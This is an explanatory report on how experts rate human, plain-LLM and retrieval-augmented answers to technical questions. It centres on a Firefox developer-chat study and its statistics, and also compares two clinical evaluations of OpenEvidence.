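# How expert raters compare human, general-LLM and retrieval-augmented answers to technical questions, and what such studies can show

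## Three kinds of answer and what a preference rating records

Expert preference studies of technical question answering ask people who know the subject to judge answers from different sources. In the three-way form, each question has an answer from a person, an answer from a general LLM (a large language model working only from what it learned in training) and an answer from a retrieval-augmented system, which searches a document collection and gives the results to an LLM to use in its answer. The raters normally do not know which source wrote each answer. Researchers run such studies to learn whether a machine could take over some of the questions that busy specialists now answer, and whether the search step improves the answers enough to be worth adding.

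*A Comparison of Conversational Models and Humans in Answering Technical Questions* (Correia, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) compares three answers to a question from a Firefox developers' chat room. Someone had compiled the browser from source and found it slower than an "artifact build", which downloads ready-compiled parts from Mozilla. They asked how to turn on optimisation for Speedometer 2.1, a test of browser speed. The first answer was a colleague's reply in the chat. The second came from GPT-4o, serving as the general LLM, which recommended the command `./mach build --enable-release` and warned against debug builds. The third came from the same model with passages from Firefox's code and documentation in its prompt. The article prints only GPT-4o's unaided answer, but an expert commented on all three. The expert said the human reply was right, the unaided answer "just does something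 that doesn't exist", and the retrieval-augmented answer came close but left out `--enable-release` or anything like it.

### How retrieval works

Much of the work in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) happens before anyone asks a question. The builders choose a corpus, which is the collection of documents the system will search, and a program splits each document into short passages. In the tests reported in *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), passages had at most 100 words, and a technology corpus of 638,509 documents became 1,252,402 passages. A separate model, called an encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors in an index.

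When a question q arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the slow-build question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on compiler settings is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on translating menus is (1, 0). The compiler passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the menu passage scores 0.6, so the compiler passage ranks higher.

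The system keeps the K best passages, which Han and colleagues call C_q, and adds them to the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets K to five, opens the prompt with "Based on the following context, answer the question", and uses GPT-5 to write the answer. The model writes one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}, q, C_q), where q is the question. A general LLM does the same without C_q.

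Mozilla's *Benchmarking*, a page of its developer documentation, has a good passage for the question about the slow build. It explains that local builds compile Rust code at optimisation level 1, while Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox, uses level 2. The lower level shortens compiling but makes the browser run much more slowly. Adding `ac_add_options RUSTC_OPT_LEVEL=2` to the mozconfig, the text file that holds build settings, fixes this. The page also suggests profile-guided optimisation, which may improve running speed by up to 20% but takes a long time to build. Because the asker never mentioned Rust, a keyword method, which scores passages by the words they share with the question, would have to rely on common words such as "performance". A method that uses vectors can also match passages by similarity of meaning.

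This single search before answering is the classical design. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a shift towards agents that search repeatedly and revise their plan as they find evidence. The agents in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) can explore a project's files with ordinary search commands, without an index. A rating of a single-search system from 2024 or 2025 is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that searches repeatedly.

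### What retrieval can add, and how it fails

Retrieval is mainly attractive because it can supply knowledge the model lacks, such as the conventions of one project or facts newer than its training. A team can update the system by changing the index, without retraining the model (*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, 2025). If the system also shows the passages it retrieved, the asker can check the answer against them.

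Someone has to keep the corpus current, though. Another newcomer in the Firefox chat asked how to use Mercurial, the version-control tool Mozilla then used, to get the source code as it stood on a certain date. GPT-4o gave a one-line command, and the rater liked it. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Git Migration Status* (2025), the project moved its main source to Git on 30 April 2025 and planned to archive gecko-dev, the repository Correia and colleagues had used to build their corpus. A model trained before the move or a retrieval system with an outdated index could keep recommending the old workflow.

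In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how much project material helps recent models. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, questions about ten Python projects under three conditions: no access to the project, access to the code with all documentation removed, and access to both. On 100 questions that called for documentation, the mean score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.63 with no access to 0.86 with the code and 0.93 with both. Adding the documentation improved completeness most. On 528 questions that could be answered from the code alone, documentation added less than 0.01, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did slightly worse with it. The models browsed files with search tools instead of receiving passages from a vector index, so the results bear more on access to project material in general than on classical RAG. Another LLM scored the answers,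 and no human checked the scores.

The system can fail in two main ways. It may fetch the wrong passage. Mozilla's documentation also covers sccache, a tool that makes *compiling* faster, and a search for text about faster builds could easily return that passage to someone who wants a faster *browser*. Or the system may fetch the right passage and the model may misinterpret it. The Rust passage says that level 1 "reduces build times significantly", which a model could mistake for advice to keep level 1, the setting that made the browser slow.

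Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, traced 832 wrong answers from one pipeline to the stage where each first went wrong. Their classifier attributed 239 to how the program split the documents, 262 to the search, 59 to a reranking step that reorders the search results, and 272 to the model's writing of the answer. In a typical splitting error, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search missed it. Among the writing errors, misinterpretation of the retrieved text (178) was far more common than fabrication (34). These counts are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time, and the annotators attributed errors to the search more often. Still,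 when the team split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, total errors fell to 534, while writing errors stayed about the same, at 288.

Retrieved text can also make a model too ready to answer. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), models abstained less often when given retrieved passages, and they often answered wrongly when the passages did not contain enough to settle the question. Even perfect retrieval has limits. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), models given the specifications and source code of exactly the functions a programming task required still wrote worse code than models trained on examples from the same library.

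### Helpful, comprehensive, concise

Correia and colleagues asked their raters about helpfulness, comprehensiveness and conciseness, words whose everyday meanings overlap. Helpfulness is how far an answer gives real assistance with the question. Comprehensiveness is how far it contains everything essential to a full response. Conciseness is how far it says what is needed without superfluous material.

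GPT-4o's unaided answer on the slow build is three sentences long and has little padding, so a rater might well tick "concise", but could hardly call it helpful if its one concrete instruction fails. The rater might tick "helpful" but not "comprehensive" for the retrieval-augmented answer, which is nearly right but missing a piece. An answer that repeated the whole *Benchmarking* page, including its advice on graphics acceleration and timer precision, would be comprehensive but make the two lines the asker needs hard to find.

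The Mercurial question produced a trade-off of this sort. The rater liked GPT-4o's answer because it gave only the command, without the instructions for copying the repository that the retrieval-augmented answer added. The human reply suggested an alternative to Mercurial, which the rater thought was perhaps more helpful generally, but it gave no details. The best answer depends on how much the newcomer already knows, which the rater has to guess.

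Conciseness is the hardest of the three to judge. Under the definition, an answer that omits something necessary isn't concise, however short it is. A rater who goes by length alone will still mark a short but incomplete answer as concise, and the study will then record brevity as conciseness.

### Absolute and comparative ratings

Raters can judge each answer on its own as helpful or not (an absolute rating) or choose the most helpful of several (a comparative rating). Correia and colleagues collected both. Their raters first ticked boxes under each answer, then chose one of the three answers for each quality. They also asked raters which answer they would prefer to see in practice.

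Absolute and comparative ratings can favor different sources even when raters are consistent. Suppose two sources answer the same ten questions. Source A gives nine adequate answers and one useless one, while source B gives seven excellent answers and three useless ones. On absolute ratings A leads, with nine helpful answers to seven. On comparative ratings B wins seven questions and A wins two, with no winner on the tenth because both answers are useless. Someone choosing an assistant to work unsupervised might pick A because it gives fewer useless answers, while a specialist who can quickly discard bad answers might pick B.

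Studies that compare answers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one source's answer to another's. In 2024, Han and colleagues used LLMs as judges and found that the strongest model they tested had a win rate of 41.3% against human-written answers. That figure does not show whether the losing answers were wrong or only slightly worse.

The format may also change which qualities influence a judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that LLM judges favoured assertive and long-winded answers more when choosing between two than when scoring each alone, although they were instructed to assess only whether the answer did what the prompt asked. Human experts may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to treat the two formats as interchangeable.

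### Preferred, correct and useful

These ratings all record what a reader thought of an answer. They don't directly measure whether the answer is correct, which depends on how Firefox's build system behaves, or whether it is useful, which depends on what happens when the asker acts on it.

The slow-build question shows how much these can differ. Mozilla's *Configuring Build Options* lists `--enable-release` as a mozconfig line that turns on full optimisation for Rust code along with more conservative settings, so GPT-4o had named a real option but put it in the wrong place. The expert's verdict was fair about the command but a little harsh on the idea behind it. The expert advised looking at the "shippable" mozconfigs in the source tree, but Mozilla warns that its production configurations "aren't really appropriate for local builds". A developer who wants release-level speed may have good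 reason to ignore that warning, but the two authoritative sources still disagree about what the asker should do, and a preference rating would not record that disagreement.

An answer's usefulness would show in the asker's next Speedometer score and in how long it took to get there. A correct answer recommending profile-guided optimisation could require a long build for a small gain. A wrong command that fails at once might lead the asker to search for the option's name and find the right page within minutes. Asking raters which answer they would prefer in practice comes closest to measuring usefulness, but they are predicting what would help someone else.

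Correia and colleagues accept that their criteria may miss accuracy, actionability and developers' trust. A single overall preference records even less. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) points out that it does not reveal the particular errors in a long answer, so that project had experts mark the faulty words and sentences individually. People can also prefer help that benefits them less. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged whether claims were true with the aid of AI-written information in several rhetorical styles. The style they liked best produced no gain in accuracy that remained significant after statistical correction, and the style that improved accuracy most ranked only in the middle of their preferences.

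### Why researchers ask experts

Preference is an indirect measure, but marking answers against a key works poorly for open-ended questions because no single key exists. Setting the Rust level and pointing to the release configurations are both reasonable replies to the slow-build question, yet they share almost no words. Han and colleagues illustrate the problem for automatic marking with a question about why a company should go public. One short reference answer is "get money", and their own careful human-written answer runs to 38 words and shares only the word "money" with it. The usual overlap score, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of both texts, so the added explanation lowers the longer answer's score to 2 × 1 / (38 + 2) = 0.05 out of a possible 1.

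A person has to read the answers, and a reader without the relevant knowledge may miss the errors that matter. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers judged the accuracy of short answers, some correct and some with several major factual errors planted in them. The correct answers scored 963 on the Elo scale, which turns the results of paired contests into points, and the faulty ones scored 955. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Skill at reading helps even without specialist knowledge. *LongEval* (2023) tested people on spotting planted errors in summaries, and crowd workers were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. But readers can check a summary against its source, whereas a nonexistent build command reads as smoothly as a real one, and only someone who knows the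 build system is likely to notice the error.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) followed that reasoning and hired specialists in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers and write a paragraph defending each choice. Their reasons combined completeness, factual accuracy and other qualities differently from one judgement to the next. The experts in *Style Over Substance* caught many more factual errors than the crowd workers did, but still missed some. When rating helpfulness, they also favoured long answers more strongly than the crowd workers did.

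## The Firefox study, step by step

The Firefox study grew out of a smaller one on PDF.js, Mozilla's software for displaying PDF files in a browser. In *Unveiling the Potential of a Conversational Agent in Developer Support* (2024), Correia, Nicholson and colleagues tested DevMentorAI, a retrieval-augmented assistant they had built to search a project's source code and documentation. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team chose over GPT-4 to save money. They took 14 questions and their human replies from the PDF.js chat room and put the same questions to DevMentorAI. The main developer of PDF.js then rated his satisfaction with every answer from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 4 (completely satisfied). DevMentorAI scored higher than the human reply on 8 questions, the same on 3 and lower on 3.

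Some of these comparisons were very uneven. One person wanted a 200 MB file to download faster, and the human reply was "Download it and use an other viewer." The expert gave that reply 0 and DevMentorAI's polite explanation 3, so DevMentorAI won partly because the human reply was rude. Another person asked how to link to a zoomed-in spot on a page. DevMentorAI scored 0 because it gave the format described in the project's documentation, which was wrong, and a retrieval system will repeat the mistakes in its corpus. The human, who knew that PDF coordinates start at the bottom left of the page, scored 4.

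With one rater and 14 questions, the result could only be suggestive. The study also didn't include a general LLM, so it couldn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo would have done as well without retrieval. The rating questions referred to "the human answer" and "the bot's answer", so the expert apparently knew which answers came from the machine, although Correia and colleagues later described the assessment as blind.

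The Firefox study was carried out in 2024, published in October 2025 and scheduled for presentation on 17 April 2026 at ICSE, the main academic conference on software engineering. It used 52 questions, eight raters and separate criteria instead of a single satisfaction score. The most useful addition is a third source of answers, GPT-4o without retrieval. A team that already has access to a general LLM needs to know what it would gain by building a search system around it, which the PDF.js study could not show.

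### From 77,900 messages to 52 questions

A Firefox developer among the authors picked three public rooms on Matrix, the chat network that Mozilla's developers use. One is for introductions, one for developers in general and one for work on desktop Firefox. The team exported each room's full history, merged consecutive messages from the same person and sorted the results with simple text patterns. When people on Matrix quote a message to answer it, the quoted line begins with ">", so the team's script counted a message as a reply to a question if it contained a line that began with ">" and ended with a question mark.

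The export held about 77,900 messages, of which 6,895 dated from 2024. The script marked 229 of those as replies to questions. The team read all 229 to confirm that each contained a clear question and a human answer, and dropped none at this stage.

Two evaluators then went through the 229 separately. They excluded questions that were not about Firefox's source code, documentation or features, or about how to contribute. They also excluded follow-ups to earlier questions, questions with too little context for an expert or a model to work with, questions tied to a particular moment or version, and messages that were not questions. They discussed 15 disagreements in person and kept a question only if both agreed, which left 66.

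In the final step, a Firefox developer removed 14 more questions. Some had human answers that only sent the asker to another room or person, some were not about Firefox, and others were misleading or irrelevant. This left 52 of the 229 questions (22.7%).

The filter let a few odd cases through. *Exploring Conversational Agents for Developer Guidance on Software Dependability Issues* (Correia, 2025), a doctoral thesis, lists the questions, answers and ratings in an appendix. One human answer reads, in full, "Ask in Firefox Desktop Development, probably they know", although the final review should have removed such redirections. One question, about whether to use the passive voice in technical documents, has nothing to do with Firefox. More importantly, the filter kept only questions that had already received a human reply, which makes the human baseline look better than it would if unanswered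 questions were included.

### The machine answers

Both machine answers came from GPT-4o and used the same basic prompt. The team told the model that the question came from a Firefox developers' chat and asked for a direct answer in one paragraph, "as long replies may disturb the chat". They added the length limit after early trials produced answers too long and detailed for a chat room. For the unaided answers, a researcher typed the prompt into the ChatGPT website.

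The team produced the retrieval-augmented answers with Truefoundry's *Cognita*, an open-source framework for building such systems. It indexes only new or changed documents, which makes it easier to keep a corpus current. Cognita also offers refinements such as splitting a question into parts or reordering the search results, but Correia and colleagues describe only searching by similarity and adding the retrieved passages to the prompt.

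Cognita could not read source-code files, so the team extended it to do so. They then loaded code, documentation, wiki pages and web documents from gecko-dev, the public copy of Firefox's source on GitHub. To check the result, they ran sample queries on important Firefox topics and judged the top passages relevant and accurate. Creating the vectors took about 24 hours and cost about $28. Generating the answers cost $3, and each answer took less than five seconds.

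Some of the answers visibly draw on the corpus. The retrieval-augmented system recommended that the developer with the slow build add three lines to the mozconfig file, including the Rust setting from Mozilla's *Benchmarking* page, while unaided GPT-4o never mentioned Rust.

The ratings below describe GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now old. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it available through the API for the time being. A newer model could change or close the gap between unaided and retrieval-augmented answers.

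### Eight engineers and one form

Eight Mozilla engineers rated the answers. Six of them had more than 10 years' professional experience, and their time contributing to Mozilla ranged from 1–3 years to more than 10. They were not especially confident in their assessments, with four rating their confidence 3, three rating it 4 and one rating it 5.

Each of the eight engineers received ten questions, six of their own and four that everyone shared, making 52 different questions in total. The main results use only the 48 unshared questions. Only one engineer therefore judged each answer in those results, and if that engineer misread an answer or had unusual tastes, no second opinion balances the error.

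For each question, the engineer saw the three answers in random order and without their sources. Each answer had three boxes below it, for helpful, comprehensive and concise, and an empty box counted as a no. The team and a Mozilla manager had agreed on yes-or-no boxes to keep the workload down. The engineer then chose one answer as the most helpful, one as the most comprehensive, one as the "most concise without being incomplete", and one as the answer they would prefer to see in practice. These choices had no option for a tie or for "none of them". The engineer could add comments in a text box at the end.

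The team used the four shared questions to measure agreement between the engineers. They calculated Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. They report two values that they class as substantial agreement (0.67 and 0.69), one as moderate (0.45) and one as only fair (0.31), but do not explain what each refers to. The engineers judged four qualities (the three criteria and the overall preference) on four shared questions, so the 0.31 could mean that they agreed less on one question, which would call for a clearer question, or on one criterion, which would call for a clearer definition.

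### The ratings

The table gives the share of the 48 questions on which each source earned a tick, then how often the engineer chose that source over the other two. The percentages for these choices fit a total of 43 questions, or 42 for conciseness, so the engineers seem to have left some choices blank.

| | Human | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as helpful | 38 (79%) | 26 (54%) | 36 (75%) |
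| Ticked as comprehensive | 26 (54%) | 19 (40%) | 30 (62.5%) |
| Ticked as concise | 12 (25%) | 14 (29%) | 11 (23%) |
| Chosen as most helpful | 30% | 23% | 46.5% |
| Chosen as most comprehensive | 21% | 23% | 56% |
| Chosen as most concise | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Preferred in practice | 35% | 26% | 39.5% |

Engineers ticked human answers as helpful most often, but they chose the retrieval-augmented answer as the most helpful about one and a half times as often as the human one. These results can differ because engineers could tick more than one answer per question. On 22 of the 48 questions they ticked all three, and then had to choose the most helpful of them. The human answer was the only helpful one on five questions, the retrieval-augmented answer on two and the unaided answer on one.

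Engineers marked more than half of the human answers as comprehensive but chose them as the most comprehensive only 21% of the time, slightly less often than unaided GPT-4o's answers. Correia and colleagues suggest that people answering in a chat are short of time or assume the asker already knows the background.

Raters ticked few answers of any kind as concise, although the prompt had limited the machine answers to one paragraph. They ticked all three answers as concise on only one question. They also seem to have used the word more loosely than the form defined it. For example, when a developer asked how to get debug logs from a local build, the engineer wrote that only the human answer was correct, yet ticked both machine answers as concise.

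The team tested the differences in ticks with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (p) of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the source of the answer made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The team also reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a tick for two sources. Human answers had 38 ticks for helpfulness and 10 blanks, so their odds were 38/10 = 3.8. For unaided GPT-4o the odds were 26/22 = 1.18, so the odds ratio is 3.8/1.18, or about 3.2.

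That difference was significant (p = 0.017). Retrieval also did significantly better than unaided GPT-4o on comprehensiveness (p = 0.041), with odds about two and a half times as high. The odds ratio between those two sources was almost the same for helpfulness, but the p-value was 0.054, just above the 0.05 threshold. None of the other six comparisons was close to significant. The p-values for human versus retrieval-augmented answers were 0.81 for helpfulness, 0.53 for comprehensiveness and 1.00 for conciseness. Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as independent, though here they answered the same questions.

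The team then used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely each quality was associated with the overall preference. The correlation with the preferred answer was 0.84 for the answer chosen as most helpful, 0.76 for most comprehensive and 0.51 for most concise. The team takes this to mean that developers value brevity but care more about getting help, even in a chat room. But the same engineer made all four choices in one sitting, so the correlations cannot show that helpfulness caused the preference.

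The preferred answer sometimes differed from the one chosen as most helpful or most comprehensive. One developer asked why a line of Firefox code had two exclamation marks in front of a function call. The engineer chose the retrieval-augmented answer as both the most helpful and the most comprehensive, but preferred the human's one-sentence reply in practice. The engineer explained that for a simple question it was probably better to be brief and leave room for a follow-up.

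### What the engineers wrote

Three researchers sorted the engineers' comments into themes. The engineers praised unaided GPT-4o for being clear and direct, and criticised it for stating wrong things confidently. The study's main example of a confident mistake is GPT-4o's answer on the slow build. The thesis also quotes the human answer: "you probably want an --enable-release build with PGO" (profile-guided optimisation). The human named the same option as GPT-4o, but without the faulty command. The engineer chose the human answer in all four categories.

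GPT-4o also invented things. Someone asked where to file a suggestion for improving the pop-up that Windows shows when a user presses a media key. GPT-4o attributed the pop-up to a file named `MediaControlPopup.cpp`, which the engineer could not find in Firefox. The human reply identified the right code but did not say where to file the suggestion, and the retrieval-augmented answer named a place that might have been wrong. The engineer marked none of the three answers as helpful but chose the retrieval-augmented one as the most helpful. An answer can therefore win in the second half of the table simply because the others were worse.

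Retrieval did not prevent errors of this kind. When a developer asked for documentation on how to request code reviews, the retrieval-augmented answer explained the syntax correctly but linked to a section that does not exist. The human's answer gave a working link but no explanation. The engineer still preferred the retrieval-augmented answer, perhaps because its explanation made the link unnecessary.

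The human answers did best when the asker had misunderstood something. One developer could not get a branding option to work in the mozconfig file. Both machine answers treated the option as correct and suggested troubleshooting steps, such as checking file paths or cleaning the build directory. The human replied, "Unintuitively, it's --enable-official-branding". The engineer noted that the asker had used the wrong option and that the advice in the machine answers would have wasted the asker's time. On another question, about drawing vertical text, both machine answers explained how to rotate text instead, "which is not the same at all".

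But people answering in a chat room are often busy. One developer wanted a function that opens a new browser window and reports back when the window is ready. A colleague replied that a set of testing tools had "some such thing" but that they could not remember its name, adding "on the phone sorry". That colleague was later one of the eight raters and recognised the reply. They wrote that the retrieval-augmented answer was more useful than the human one, "which was written on a rush (by me, lol)". Hiding the sources had failed in this case, though the colleague did not favour their own answer. Unaided GPT-4o had suggested a real function that does not report back in the way the developer needed.

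Sometimes the question was ambiguous. When someone asked what "background profiles" were, the engineer could think of several meanings, found all three answers bad or misleading, and ticked no boxes and chose no answer. The engineer thought a clarifying question would have been more useful. A person in the chat could have asked one, but the study compared single replies, and the prompt instructed the models to answer directly.

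### The authors' conclusions and limits

Correia and colleagues conclude that adding retrieval to GPT-4o makes its answers notably more helpful and comprehensive, and that retrieval-augmented answers can match the overall quality of human ones. They suggest that such a system could answer routine questions that would otherwise go to Firefox's senior developers and help newcomers learn their way around the project, with people still available for other questions. They also want the system's answers to be shorter.

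The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. The gain in comprehensiveness over GPT-4o alone is significant and agrees with the engineers' choices, while the gain in helpfulness narrowly missed significance. The claim that retrieval can match human answers depends on finding no significant difference. When discussing conciseness, the paper warns that such a result does not show two sources to be equivalent, and the warning applies equally to helpfulness. The paper's complaint that the retrieval-augmented answers were wordy comes mainly from the comments, since those answers received 11 ticks for conciseness and the human answers received 12.

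The paper lists several limitations. The one-paragraph rule may have favoured concise answers over comprehensive ones. All the questions came from chat rooms, so the results may not hold for mailing lists or bug reports, even within Firefox. All the raters worked for Mozilla and may have leaned towards answers that sounded like their colleagues'. Outside raters would avoid that problem but would know less about Firefox. The team also analysed the ratings in aggregate, without allowing for some raters being stricter than others. They recommend that future work use mixed-effects models, which can separate a rater's habits from the quality of the answers.

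The Firefox study tested one model and one retrieval set-up on one project. Firefox has extensive public documentation, and a retrieval system would have less to find on a project with less documentation. The researchers plan to repeat the evaluation on other projects and with the people who would use the answers.

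## Choosing the questions and the human answers

A preference study reports an average over its questions, so the choice of questions can decide who wins. Suppose a team of engineers receives 100 questions. Seventy make sense on their own, and 30 depend on an earlier conversation or on something that changed last week. Raters prefer a model's answer to a colleague's on 60% of the self-contained questions but only 20% of the rest. Over all 100 questions, the model wins 42 + 6 = 48 times. If the researchers drop the 30 context-dependent questions, they will report a win rate of 60%, even though the answers haven't changed.

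Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real systems in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, which put three sets of Chinese-language questions to the same ten systems. One was OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. On 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, every system got at least 311 right. On 852 short cases that stated the clinical question and supplied only the facts needed to answer it, OpenEvidence came seventh. On 365 real laboratory reports, where the systems had to identify the problem themselves, it came first. An LLM marked the cases and reports against physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain. The lists differed between the two sets, so difficulty alone may not explain the change in rank. Still, a study that used only the short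 cases would have missed OpenEvidence's lead on the laboratory reports.

### Real, written and public questions

Questions from a log of real use are closest to what a working system will face, but people choose which tool to ask. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for tricky cases. A log from either tool would give a skewed picture of his questions.

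Query logs show which questions are common. Diagnosis accounted for only 13.9% of the queries that US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence over two and a half years, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026). Treatment accounted for 33.1%, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors about the same research. A test made up of diagnostic puzzles would therefore provide little information about most of the questions these clinicians ask.

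Experts who write their own questions can cover a subject evenly and choose questions with known answers, but the questions then depend on what the experts were reading. *Battle of the Bots* (2025) tested 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, written from international guidelines. One asked about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The guideline names smoking, on weak evidence but with full expert consensus, while most of the tools chose a more familiar risk such as diabetes. A retrieval system with that guideline in its corpus has an advantage. Similarly, Firefox questions written from Mozilla's documentation are almost certain to have answers in a corpus that includes it, whereas questions from a chat room may not.

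Public benchmarks are cheap and let researchers compare results with earlier studies. But a model may have seen the questions in training, and the questions become too easy. Bruce (2026) reported in September that an OpenEvidence model had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Once several systems score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer rank them.

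### What exclusions remove

Researchers usually have good reasons to exclude questions. A rater reading "is the build broken again?" six months later can't know which build it was. But exclusions tend to favour particular sources. A question about this week's release suits a retrieval system with a fresh index, or a colleague who was in yesterday's meeting. A vague question suits a person who knows the asker or can ask what they meant. Removing both kinds leaves stable, self-contained questions, where a general LLM is strongest. The Firefox study filtered out both kinds, so it may have understated how much retrieval adds to GPT-4o, and how much colleagues add to GPT-4o with or without retrieval.

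The researchers can often keep such questions by giving every source the preceding messages, recording the date on which an answer had to be right, and collecting the ratings soon afterwards. They can then report the results for these questions separately. If they must drop some, they should publish the number that each rule removed, so that readers can work out how much the result could change. In the example at the start of this section, the model won 42 of the 70 questions that remained, or 60%. Its win rate over all 100 questions would have been 42% if it had lost the other 30 and 72% if it had won them. The reported 60% therefore does not show that the model would win most of the questions the engineers receive.

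### Two studies of OpenEvidence with opposite results

In June 2026 two teams published blinded comparisons of OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) found that the general-purpose models gave better answers, while *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence gave better answers.

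Both studies compared a tool built around medical sources with general-purpose models that could search the web, so neither tested retrieval against no retrieval.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its in-house GPT | 620 that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026 |
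| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through the website, February 2026 | Through its API, 15 June 2026 |
| Raters | 12 US clinicians, three per answer | 149 US physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Scale | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Two answers side by side, on a five-point preference scale, for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness |
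| Layout | Each system's own | Identical for all systems |
| Who ran the rating | The researchers, independently of the vendors | OpenEvidence recruited and paid the raters and collected their ratings |

The NYU-led team added its 100 queries during peer review. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the article, the first version used only MedQA and HealthBench, a set of health conversations created by OpenAI. An OpenAI model marked the HealthBench answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity", and the journal's editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians. The team then sampled the real queries, which also had the advantage that no model could have seen them in training.

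On these queries, the general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4. The AI summaries in Google Search averaged 3.27, and the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, averaged 3.24 and 3.17 respectively. All 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools, although there was no significant difference in harmful content or invented claims.

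OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is the plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged (4 × 3.24 − 2.84) / 3 = 3.37 on the other three, still below the general-purpose models' overall scores. Poor clarity therefore seems to explain only part of why it scored lower overall. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, which suggests that it was not built to answer some of them.

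Feng and colleagues reported each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +24.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4 to 30.8. Claude Opus 4.8 had −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of comparisons on accuracy and lost 14.7%, so raters saw no difference in the other 40.3%.

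The team also checked whether OpenEvidence's lead depended on the length of its answers, visible citations, the raters' familiarity with the tool or the source of the questions. The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference, in points, for each check.

| | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, citations hidden | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
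| Citations shown | 35.7 | 46.2 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 51.6 |
| OpenEvidence's answer longer | 35.9 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| OpenEvidence's answer shorter | 17.2 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Raters without one | 22.6 | 28.7 | 44.3 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 25.3 | 18.8 |

OpenEvidence led in every row, but the size of its lead varied widely. Length mattered most for completeness, and it also helps to explain why GPT-5.5 came last, since GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. The larger lead with citations may reflect better sources, or raters may have recognised OpenEvidence by its citations.

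Two raters who saw the same pair of answers chose options within one step of each other 74% to 77% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both chose at random among the five options. Kappa, weighted so that large disagreements counted more, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the range from 0.23 to 0.38 "moderate to high", but the usual label for values between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair". The NYU-led team also found little agreement about individual answers, with values of 0.10 to 0.20 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. In both studies, the ranking became clear only after averaging many ratings.

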